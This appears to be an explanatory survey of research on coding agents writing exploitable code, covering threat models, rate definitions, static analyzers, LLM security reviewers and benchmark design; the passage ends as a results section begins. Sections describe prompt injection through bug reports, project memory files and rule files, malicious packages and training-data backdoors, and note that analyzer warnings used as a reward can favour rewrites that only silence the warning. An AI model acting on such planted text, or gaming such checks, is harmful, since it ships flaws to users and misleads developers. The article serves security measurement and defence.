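# Measuring whether coding agents introduce exploitable vulnerabilities under adversarial pressure

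## What is being measured

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read a repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. Developers ask agents to fix bugs, add features or build whole applications, and often accept the result with little checking. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project) first drafted by an agent rose from 17% to more than 40% between March and September 2026. In popular repositories, 58.2% of agent-written pull requests received no explicit review.

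Security researchers measure how often coding agents produce code that an outsider could exploit. They test agents under ordinary conditions and under adversarial pressure, where someone plants misleading bug reports, files or packages for the agent to find. The published rates are hard to compare because research teams define insecure results and successful attacks differently.

### From request to patch

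A language model on its own only produces text. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software that gives the model tools and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it sends its final message.

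According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude typically responds to a request to fix failing tests by running the tests, reading the error output, searching for the relevant source files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. The developer gets back a patch, a set of edits to merge into the project.

Everything the agent reads, including error messages, source files and web pages, ends up in the same prompt as the developer's request. The agent also acts with the developer's access to the machine. Claude Code, for example, can run any command the developer could, subject to permission settings. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The final tests usually check whether the program works, so a patch can pass all of them without anyone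 having looked for security flaws.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and a file import that works

MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes a weakness from a vulnerability. A weakness is a condition in software that can, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which an attacker can exploit to cause harm. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) registers individual vulnerabilities. One CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE entries, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Others use the term "vulnerability" more loosely. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions,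 some of which also cover flaws that somebody could trigger by accident.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a feature that unpacks users' uploaded archives into a folder. Each file in an archive has a stored name, which can include directions to move up out of the current folder. The simplest code joins the folder's path to the stored name and writes the file there. This works for every ordinary archive, but an attacker can craft a file name that leads out of the folder, causing the application to write the attacker's file elsewhere on the server, perhaps over a configuration file. *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction*, a page in GitHub's documentation for its static analyzer CodeQL, classifies this flaw as CWE-22. A short check on the name before the program writes anything prevents it.

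A functional test for this feature uploads a normal archive and checks that the right files appear in the right folder. The vulnerable code passes any number of such tests because none of them contains a hostile file name. An exploit test sends the crafted archive to the running program and checks for a file outside the folder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to explain why functional tests cannot catch such flaws. In that benchmark, one agent rebuilt an import service and wrote 33 checks for it. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because of a different flaw in how it parsed the uploaded files.

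Whether the archive flaw is exploitable depends on where the code is used. Anyone can supply the input if the code sits behind a public upload form, but no attacker does if it is in a script that a developer runs only on archives they made. MITRE (2009) described a weakness as a general type of developer error, independent of context, which may have no security relevance until it appears in deployed software that attackers can reach. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks through bug reports, gives three conditions for an exploitable vulnerability. The vulnerable function must be present in the code, the program must be able to reach it, and specific inputs must make it produce an observable harmful effect.

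The archive flaw is old and has been hard to eliminate. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that supports open-source security, lists a critical instance in Python's own tar-extraction code, CVE-2007-4559. Python did not filter archive entries by default until version 3.14, according to OSV's security advisory *PSF-2025-7* (2025). *P2Patch* (2026) describes another project whose maintainers added a check in 2016. The check compared paths character by character, so it let through a neighbouring folder whose name began with the protected folder's name. The maintainers corrected it more than nine years later. A test that replayed the originally reported attack would have passed throughout that time. This is why Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, treat a failed security test as proof of a flaw but do not treat a pass as proof of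 safety.

### Degrees of pressure

Studies of coding agents differ in how much of the agent's surroundings an attacker controls. In studies without adversarial pressure, the attacker controls none of it. The developer sets a benign task in a repository no one has tampered with, and any vulnerabilities come from the agent's own mistakes. The attacker acts only after deployment and controls only the input to the finished program. Guo and colleagues use this threat model and assume that the task requirements and tests are trustworthy.

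The next degree adds insecure code that earlier programmers accidentally left in the repository, which the agent reads while looking for patterns to follow. Nobody is steering the agent at this degree either. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, only the researchers change the surrounding code, switching it between a secure and an insecure version while keeping the task the same. They don't study deliberately planted bad code, although they note that it would exploit the same mechanism.

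In a planted-text attack, the attacker writes something the agent will read. Chen and colleagues let the attacker write the bug report and see the resulting patches, but not change the source code or the testing pipeline. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026), the attacker controls one file in the repository, of the kind that harnesses load as project guidance at the start of every session. The attacker cannot change the developer's request, the rest of the repository, the model or the tests. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a similar attacker as the least sophisticated of three levels. This attacker can post issues, code comments or web pages, but cannot alter the agent's system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions.

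Such attacks rely on prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to an architecture in which the model receives the developer's instructions and outside material as a single stream of text, with no structural boundary between them. A misleading bug report is a borderline case because acting on bug reports is the agent's job, so the attacker may need only a false description of what the program should do, rather than a hidden command.

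In a malicious package attack, the attacker controls a software library that the project might install, but does not control the project or the agent. The harmful code is in the dependency rather than in the lines the agent wrote, so a review of the agent's patch may reveal only a new entry in the list of dependencies. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) calls this type of attack particularly devious when earlier versions of the library were trustworthy and a minor upgrade made it malicious.

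In the last degree, the attacker has tampered with the model's training by poisoning the data or building in a hidden trigger that elicits unsafe code. The developer, the request and the repository can all be benign. Chen and colleagues point out that attackers rarely have the access to training processes that this requires.

The order reflects how far an attacker reaches into the agent's work, which does not predict the damage. In the small study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, hostile memory files had no consistent effect on code security, whereas Sun and colleagues found a large effect from insecure code that already happened to be in C and C++ projects.

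### Two outcomes that studies often mix

An attack on a coding agent can cause harm in two ways. The agent may write vulnerable code that the developer merges and ships. This harms the people who use or operate the software, but only later, if an attacker finds and exploits the flaw. Or the agent may run an attacker's command on the developer's machine, for example to steal passwords. This harms the developer first, and immediately, and the agent's patch may still be flawless.

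Whether an agent writes exploitable code and whether it executes harmful commands need different measurements. Santos de Moura and colleagues test the generated code and explicitly exclude command execution and credential theft. Liu and colleagues loaded poisoned rule files into projects, gave the assistants normal coding tasks and recorded which commands they executed. The resulting success rates, between 41% and 84%, therefore don't measure how often the assistants wrote exploitable code. Maloyan and Namiot list inserting malicious or vulnerable code as one of five attacker goals, alongside data theft, privilege escalation, disruption and lasting access. A success rate pooled over all five would be of little use for assessing the code.

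Attacks on the developer can overlap with vulnerabilities in the software the agent writes. Liu and colleagues found that blocking the agent's access to the terminal is not a full defence, since injected instructions can lead it to write harmful system calls into source files that the developer later runs. OSV notes that installing a Python package from source allows arbitrary code to run during the build. A malicious package could therefore harm both the developer at installation and the software's users after release.

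### One hundred attempts, several rates

Suppose researchers plant a misleading bug report and let an agent attempt the archive import 100 times. The attacker wants a patch that works but contains the flaw, because a broken patch would probably never be merged.

| | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes functional tests | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Fails functional tests | 15 | 5 | 20 |
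| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

These hundred attempts yield at least five defensible rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Flaw rate | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Flawed share of passing patches | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Correct-and-secure rate | 50 / 100 | 50% |

For a developer who merges whatever passes the tests, the relevant figure is 37.5%, the chance that a merged patch carries the flaw. An attacker cares about the 30% of all attempts that pass the tests and carry the flaw. A company choosing between agents will mostly want the 50%, the share of attempts that produce correct and secure code. A newspaper could report the same agent as insecure 30%, 37.5% or 45% of the time, or 50% if it counted every attempt that was not both correct and secure.

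The attack success rate depends on the attacker's goal. If any flaw counted as a success, whether or not the patch worked, the rate in the example would be 45%. Chen and colleagues report one rate over all patches and another over correct patches only. The attack success rate also needs a baseline. Guo and colleagues count the same event, code that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, without an attacker. If the agent in the example made this mistake in 25 of 100 attempts without an attack, the planted bug report would account for only five percentage points of the 30%.

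Rates that ignore whether the code works are the easiest to misread. As Wu and colleagues observe, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Suppose a second agent passes the functional tests in only 40 of 100 attempts, and the flaw appears in 10 of those and in 10 of the failed attempts. Its flaw rate is 20%, compared with 45% for the first agent, its attack success rate is 10% instead of 30%, and 25% of its passing patches are flawed instead of 37.5%. The second agent does better on all three measures, but its correct-and-secure rate is only 30%, against 50% for the first, so a developer gets usable code from it less often. Real techniques show a similar problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that most existing techniques for making generated code more secure reduced its functionality, and that nearly all failed to improve the joint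 score for functionality and security.

Papers use different names for these metrics. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on retrieving security knowledge, defines a "Secure Rate" that disregards functionality and a second metric restricted to working code. The first agent would score 55% on the former and 62.5% on the latter. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses the correct-and-secure rate but allows several tries. If *s* of *n* attempts at a task are both correct and secure, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly drawn attempts is correct and secure equals 1 − C(*n*−*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With *s* = 50 and *n* = 100, this gives 50% for one try and 97% for five. The five-try figure is useful only to a developer who can tell which of the five patches are correct and secure.

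The share of attempts counted as insecure depends partly on how a study treats code that fails to compile. Santos de Moura and colleagues count such code as not secure. If the five attempts without the flaw in the bottom row had failed to compile, that rule would raise the share of insecure attempts from 45% to 50%, although none of the five contains anything to exploit. Every rate also depends on the security oracle, which is whatever a study uses to decide that code is vulnerable. The oracle might be an exploit test or a static analyzer, which searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it.

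Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must measure quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a careless comparison to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. Their examples come from attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests, but the conditions also apply to coding agents. If attacks through a bug report get one agent to put a flaw into a working patch 30% of the time, and attacks through a memory file get another to run a command 30% of the time, the equal rates give no grounds for calling the two agents equally safe.

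## How code is judged vulnerable, and what static analyzers miss

The example of 100 attempts took the number of flawed patches as given. In a real study, researchers have to find them, and the choice of security oracle can change the result greatly. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt 140 Python tasks, which produced 102 working solutions. Static analyzers found nothing wrong with 94% of the 102, but 87% of the 102 failed a security test.

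### How each oracle works, and how it errs

Static analyzers differ in how they search source code. Bandit parses Python code into a syntax tree and looks for risky constructions, such as a call that passes text to the operating system's shell. Semgrep uses rules that look like the code they match. Pattern rules like these produce a warning wherever the construction occurs, whether or not an attacker can influence it.

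CodeQL can also follow data through a program. It stores the code in a database, and its queries look for a path from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, where that data could do harm. In the archive import, the source would be the file name stored in the archive and the sink the operation that writes the file. If a recognised check lies on the path, the query reports nothing. Someone has to list the sources, sinks and checks in advance, so CodeQL misses flaws that start from an unlisted source and raises false alarms when the code relies on an unlisted check.

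CWEval, a set of 119 small programming tasks in five languages, uses exploit tests like the one for the archive import. De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* because a program fails only if it misbehaves on the attack input, not if it merely resembles a vulnerable pattern.

One successful attack proves that a program is exploitable, but proving it safe would require ruling out every harmful input an attacker could supply, and a test suite tries only a handful. An attack can fail on a vulnerable program because the tester picked the wrong input or because the test environment lacked something the attack needed. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026), an agent working in a sandbox without network access or external services tried to exploit 394 suspected weaknesses. It failed to trigger 208 of them and could not reach a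 verdict on another 46. The paper does not count any of these as safe.

Exploit tests can also overstate a problem. Some of the confirmed "exploits" in the same study only showed that a program used a random number generator unsuited to cryptography. Whether that matters depends on what the program uses the numbers for.

A language-model judge reads the code and decides whether it is vulnerable. With plain-language instructions, one model can cover many programming languages and types of weakness. However, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that these verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context, and that the judge does not observe the program running. Comparing a reviewer's findings with a known answer is also far easier for a judge than finding flaws unaided.

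Human reviewers can consider context that no rule describes, but they are slow and do not always agree. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers decided whether each program contained one named weakness. Their reported Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Lunghi and colleagues had two engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, judge more broadly whether each program contained anything exploitable in the context of its task. The engineers agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, a kappa of 0.36. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17.

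Some disagreements are about what should count as a flaw. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), an earlier version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, describes a function that runs whatever backup script its caller names. The paper classifies this as a command injection flaw that CodeQL missed. But the task was to run the named script, and a reviewer who assumed that only administrators could call the function might reasonably accept it.

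### Precision and recall

Researchers usually measure an oracle's errors by comparing it with one they trust more. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the oracle flags. If TP is the number of vulnerable programs flagged, FP the number of sound programs flagged and FN the number of vulnerable programs missed, then:

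- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose an analyzer flags 20 of the 100 patches in the earlier example, and 15 of these are among the 45 that contain the flaw. Its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/45, or 33%. A study that relied on this analyzer would report a flaw rate of 20% instead of 45%. In general, the reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If precision and recall are equal, the reported rate is correct even when both are low, because there are as many false alarms as missed flaws.

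Precision also needs a baseline. If 80% of the programs are vulnerable, a tool that flags programs at random will have a precision of about 80%.

### Comparisons on the same code

Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings from Semgrep and Bandit with the results of the security checks in three Python benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has security tests for each task, and BaxBench runs attacks against live web applications. For RiskyPy, a language model judged whether each program was secure. Its verdicts matched those of two engineers 74% and 72% of the time, more often than the engineers' verdicts matched each other. The table covers only programs that worked, and it pools three runs for DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model.

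| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
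| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |

On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. The precision figures there seem respectable, but they are based on only 6, 12 and 15 flagged programs. Recall is high on RiskyPy because the dataset includes only tasks where an analyzer had flagged a model's solution. A warning still did little to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones, because the analyzers flagged both almost equally often. On BaxBench, the DeepSeek programs that the analyzers flagged were slightly less likely to be exploitable than DeepSeek's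 working programs in general (38.6% against 41.0%).

These results apply to small Python programs and to one fixed configuration of two pattern-based tools. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because their later experiments required running the analyzers after every line of code, and CodeQL is too slow for that. They note that more precise data-flow analysis could change the results.

Pourleyli and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 files produced no warnings. A language model then looked for weaknesses in those 654 files, and an agent tried to exploit the ones it suggested. The agent confirmed flaws in 83 of the files (12.7%). This figure could be too low, because the agent attacked only the suggested weaknesses, or too high, because the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, both proposed and confirmed the flaws and no human checked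 the results. Most of the confirmed flaws (106 of 120) came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks with security implications, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. The 12.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a coding agent's code is exploitable when it passes these analyzers.

Dai and colleagues compared three analyzers and two language models with their own manual inspection. They sampled 44 programs that the model Mistral had written after training with a security technique called SVEN. The published counts add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable:

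| Oracle | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 60% | 43% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 60% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 53% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 50% | 100% |

The analyzers missed between 12 and 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama had perfect recall because it labeled every program vulnerable. Qwen did nearly the same, and it flagged one program for leaking secrets through its logs even though the program had no logging. Both models are now old, and the sample is too small to rank the analyzers with confidence.

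In the same study, the results depended on the analyzer. For one model on a set of 1,140 tasks, the share of programs rated secure was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. For two models on another set of tasks, a technique for making code more secure improved the Bandit score but worsened the Bearer score.

Firouzi and Ghafari used a much larger sample of 1,080 Python programs, which GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own work. One reviewer labelled all of them, and a second independently checked 108. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 40%, but about half its warnings were wrong (52% precision) and it missed nearly half the flaws (54% recall). CodeQL flagged 20%, with 67% precision and 34% recall. The paper reports 65% agreement with the human labels for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, although CodeQL's precision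 and recall imply about 68%. A tool that called every program secure would have agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time. The labels covered only the weakness each task was designed to elicit, so they can't be used to check the tools' warnings about other weaknesses.

Researchers have known for years that static analyzers miss vulnerabilities. SecurityEval, published in 2022, tested code from GitHub Copilot. According to de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL detected the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. CodeQL's recall was therefore at most 25%, even if every warning was correct. The analyzer built for CyberSecEval, another early benchmark, had a much higher recall of 79% against manual labels.

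Studies still usually rely on static analyzers to decide whether code is vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine code-generation studies from 2025 and found that eight relied on static analyzers, four of them without any manual inspection. In late 2026, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) reported that editing a model's parameters raised its "security ratio" by 15% to 25%. That ratio depends on CodeQL alone to decide which programs are secure. The improvement may well be real, but CodeQL cannot show how much of it comes from fixed flaws and how much from flaws it does not detect.

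### A dangerous call and a missing check

The static analyzers' recall in these comparisons ranges from 4% to 94%, mainly because the benchmarks contain different weaknesses. Analyzers do well when a flaw has a recognisable form. Bandit and Semgrep both have rules for evaluating text as code, running shell commands, loading Python's unsafe "pickle" format and parsing XML with the standard library, so tasks likely to elicit such calls produce many warnings. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) found that four weaknesses (command injection, SQL injection, unsafe loading of stored objects and poor input validation) made up 61% of the analyzers' findings on its benchmark.

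Missing authorisation is much harder for an analyzer to detect. Suppose a web application lets a logged-in user download an invoice by its number. If the code never checks whose invoice it is, any customer can read everyone else's. No line contains a dangerous call, and the same code would be fine for a public catalogue. A reviewer has to know who is allowed to see what to recognise the flaw, and that rule may not appear in the file. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues designed some of their tasks around authentication and authorisation, but the analyzers never reported missing authorisation (CWE-862) or cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. The researchers attribute this to the limits of applying generic rules to a standalone script.

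Static analyzers have a similar problem with leaks of confidential data. A program that returns a customer record may be correct except that it includes one field only staff should see. Unless the code marks that field as internal, neither a pattern rule nor a data-flow query has any basis for flagging it.

Analyzers also miss flaws that do leave a trace in the code. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, neither tool warned about one type of weak random number generator (CWE-338) or about password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916), though the agent confirmed 15 cases of the first and 9 of the second. More rules could help with these flaws, but a check that exists and is slightly wrong is harder to catch. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that restricted redirects to one website, but a specially written address could bypass the restriction. GPT-4o repeatedly offered this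 code as secure, and the analyzers did not flag it.

All of these comparisons use code written without an attacker, and the figures may not carry over to flaws that someone has deliberately induced.

### Feeding the warnings back to the model

Lunghi and colleagues tested whether even a weak oracle could help a model write better code. Their harness ran Semgrep after each line the model wrote. When Semgrep flagged a line, the harness deleted the code from that line onward, or from slightly earlier, and added a warning about the problem before the model resumed. One version put the warning in a code comment. The other, called Steering, put it in the user's message with a recommended fix and an instruction to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task.

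Steering raised DeepSeek's correct-and-secure rate on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share of programs judged secure rose by more, from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the functional pass rate fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. An earlier method called FDSP, which repeatedly repairs a finished program using Bandit's report, reached a correct-and-secure rate of 66.2%. It used 9.8 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own code without an analyzer gave 63.5% at 18.3 times the tokens. So the analyzer mostly reduced the number of tokens needed for the improvement. No method significantly improved the correct-and-secure rate of either Qwen model on any benchmark.

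The results depended on the kind of repair. Fixing a warning about the standard XML parser only requires swapping in a hardened one. DeepSeek ended up with a working, secure program in 30 of 99 such cases and broke the program in 2. Removing a call that evaluates text as code usually requires restructuring the program. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 of these cases and broke none, whereas Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

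False alarms did more damage than they would with human developers, who tend to ignore them. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, and one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases where the rule fired and the original program had worked, the models removed the setting, despite the instruction to put the task first. Neither users nor attackers could then reach the server. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs that the exploit tests broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but its functional pass rate also fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and its correct-and-secure rate from 38.9% to 28.6%.

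The experiment also shows why an analyzer should not grade code that a model wrote with that analyzer's help. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and produced no warnings by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure according to the independent judge rose by only 12 points. Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyzer-guided methods across three models. The warning-based measure improved significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent measure did so in only 2. Using warnings as a training signal carries the same risk. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* notes that it can reward superficial rewrites that silence a warning but leave the program exploitable.

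### What analyzers are good for

The main argument for static analyzers is that they take little time and compute. Pourleyli and colleagues needed 77 seconds to run Bandit and Semgrep on all 1,355 files. Searching the 654 clean files with a language model and attacking the suspected flaws took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens. Analyzers also give the same results each time if the version and rules stay fixed, and they examine code that no test runs. A benchmark with exploit tests needs an attack for every task, and its developers have to check that each attack works. An analyzer can scan any repository in a language it supports, even if nobody has written tests for the code.

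This makes analyzers useful as a first filter and for finding known dangerous calls in large amounts of code. Counting only the cases where tools agree can make warnings more reliable, but it misses more vulnerabilities. When Firouzi and Ghafari did this with Semgrep and CodeQL, precision rose to 76% and recall fell to 30%. A language model can also sort through the warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which models removed most of the false alarms, though coding agents used this way sometimes dismissed real vulnerabilities. Sorting also can't find flaws that the analyzer never reported.

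### Language models as security reviewers

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that review code changes for vulnerabilities before a developer merges them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight recent models on 265 real changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of these changes had introduced a vulnerability that someone later reported and fixed, while seven were repairs that left the flaw in place. For most cases, the researchers ran an attack on three versions of the program to confirm when the vulnerability appeared and when it was fixed. The attack had to fail before the change, succeed after it, and fail again after the fix.

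Each agent received the change, its description and the full repository, with no hint about the flaw and no general internet access. It got credit only for explaining the cause of the known vulnerability. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 sol at the top, and 23 of the vulnerabilities were found by none of the eight models. In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A benchmark that scored only whether the agent called the change vulnerable would have counted those as successes, but a developer acting on such a report might fix something else and leave the flaw in place.

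Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the findings matched the known flaw, so it had a reference answer, unlike the models in the study by Dai and colleagues. It agreed with a second model, Sonnet 4.6, on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. When the researchers checked 25 disagreements by hand, they agreed with Opus on 21. This is good evidence that a model can grade reviews against a known answer, but it does not show that a model can replace an exploit test when no answer is available.

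Specialised security harnesses had mixed effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3 percentage points compared with the same model in the ordinary Codex harness, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and gave developers more findings to read.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study at Airbnb, tested older models on flaws in the company's own code that bug bounty hunters, outside testers and Airbnb's engineers had found in production. In 40 pull requests that had each introduced a flaw, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws (95% confidence interval 37.5% to 67.1%), Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. When the models searched 49 versions of the repository that already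 contained a flaw, Sonnet found 71.4%, GPT-5.5 61.2% and Opus 36.7%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on pull requests was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, and the study did not validate this grading at scale.

Opus scored low on pull requests partly because it opened no files and reported nothing in 12 of the 40 cases. It often did so because the change was small and looked harmless. The models were also instructed, when reviewing pull requests, to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm.

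Neither study measured precision. A finding that doesn't match the known flaw may be a false alarm or a different real vulnerability, and nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in these projects. The recall figures therefore don't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read to catch half or three quarters of the flaws.

Adding a reviewer agent does not guarantee that vulnerabilities will be caught either. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems with GPT-4o-mini and confirmed 170 vulnerable patches that had passed the available functional checks in 1,030 runs. In systems with a reviewer agent, the reviewer had not stopped these patches. The reviewers' catch rate cannot be calculated from the 170 patches, because they exclude any flaws that reviewers did stop. The number of vulnerable patches may also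 be higher, since the researchers inspected only those flagged by Bandit or a pattern-based risk score.

Language models can detect some of the flaws that analyzers cannot. In one Airbnb case, GPT-5.5 found that a caller who was not logged in could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. But all three models consistently missed business logic flaws, vulnerable library versions, flaws that caused harm only after data passed through several services, and response fields meant only for internal use. GPT-5.5 also missed some simple flaws. Three times, it read a file containing a well-known unsafe YAML-loading call and reported nothing, though a pattern rule could have matched the call.

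## Benchmarks with no attacker

Coding agents write vulnerable code even without an attacker, so attack results have to be compared with this baseline. Researchers measure it by giving models honest requests, with no planted files or reports, and testing the resulting code. Published rates of secure code range from about 12% to above 60%, mostly because the tasks differ so much.

### From short completions to whole repositories

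In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time only completed the code a developer was typing. They gave it security-relevant tasks and checked the resulting programs, which averaged about 20 lines, for vulnerabilities with CodeQL and by hand. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable, according to de Moura and colleagues.

In BaxBench (2025), a model writes a complete web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, from scratch. The backend is then tested with attacks, which succeeded against around half of the backends that had passed the functional tests.

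Later benchmarks ask an agent to write code that works within an existing project, and they require much more of it. The average solution is 10 lines in CWEval, the set of small programming tasks that de Moura and colleagues used, and 175 lines in SusVibes, a repository benchmark. In the largest tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), the code to be replaced averages 4,120 lines.

### The design of LSCBench

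Wu and colleagues built LSCBench, published in October 2026, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 come from public CVE entries, and five security experts recreated the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their employers' code. Among the public cases, the researchers favoured hard ones, with large repositories and fixes that touched many files and lines.

They turned each vulnerability into three tasks by deleting different amounts of code:

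- A function task removes only the functions that the fix changed (a median of 94 lines).
- A file task removes every file that the fix changed (480 lines).
- A repository task removes the whole project if it has fewer than 8,000 lines, and otherwise a large part of the code around the flaw (2,480 lines).

The agent has to write the missing code from a specification that describes what the code should do and does not mention security. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, drafted the specifications without seeing the fix. A second agent and the experts then checked them for clauses that gave away the fix or required the vulnerable design.

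The researchers took the most care over the tests. Many security tests in CVE-Factory, the collection that supplied the public cases, searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass if someone added the right comment. The experts replaced these with tests that attack the running program. They accepted a set of tests only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. They also made a decoy by pasting the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments. The decoy behaves like the vulnerable program, so it can pass a security test only if that test checks the source text. The researchers dropped any task where the decoy passed the security tests. Finally, the original fix had to pass both sets of tests, and an untouched task had to fail both.

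The security tests for each task (about seven on average) target one historical vulnerability, so code that passes them could still contain others.

### What six agents left open

Wu and colleagues ran six models once on each task, without network access and at their highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

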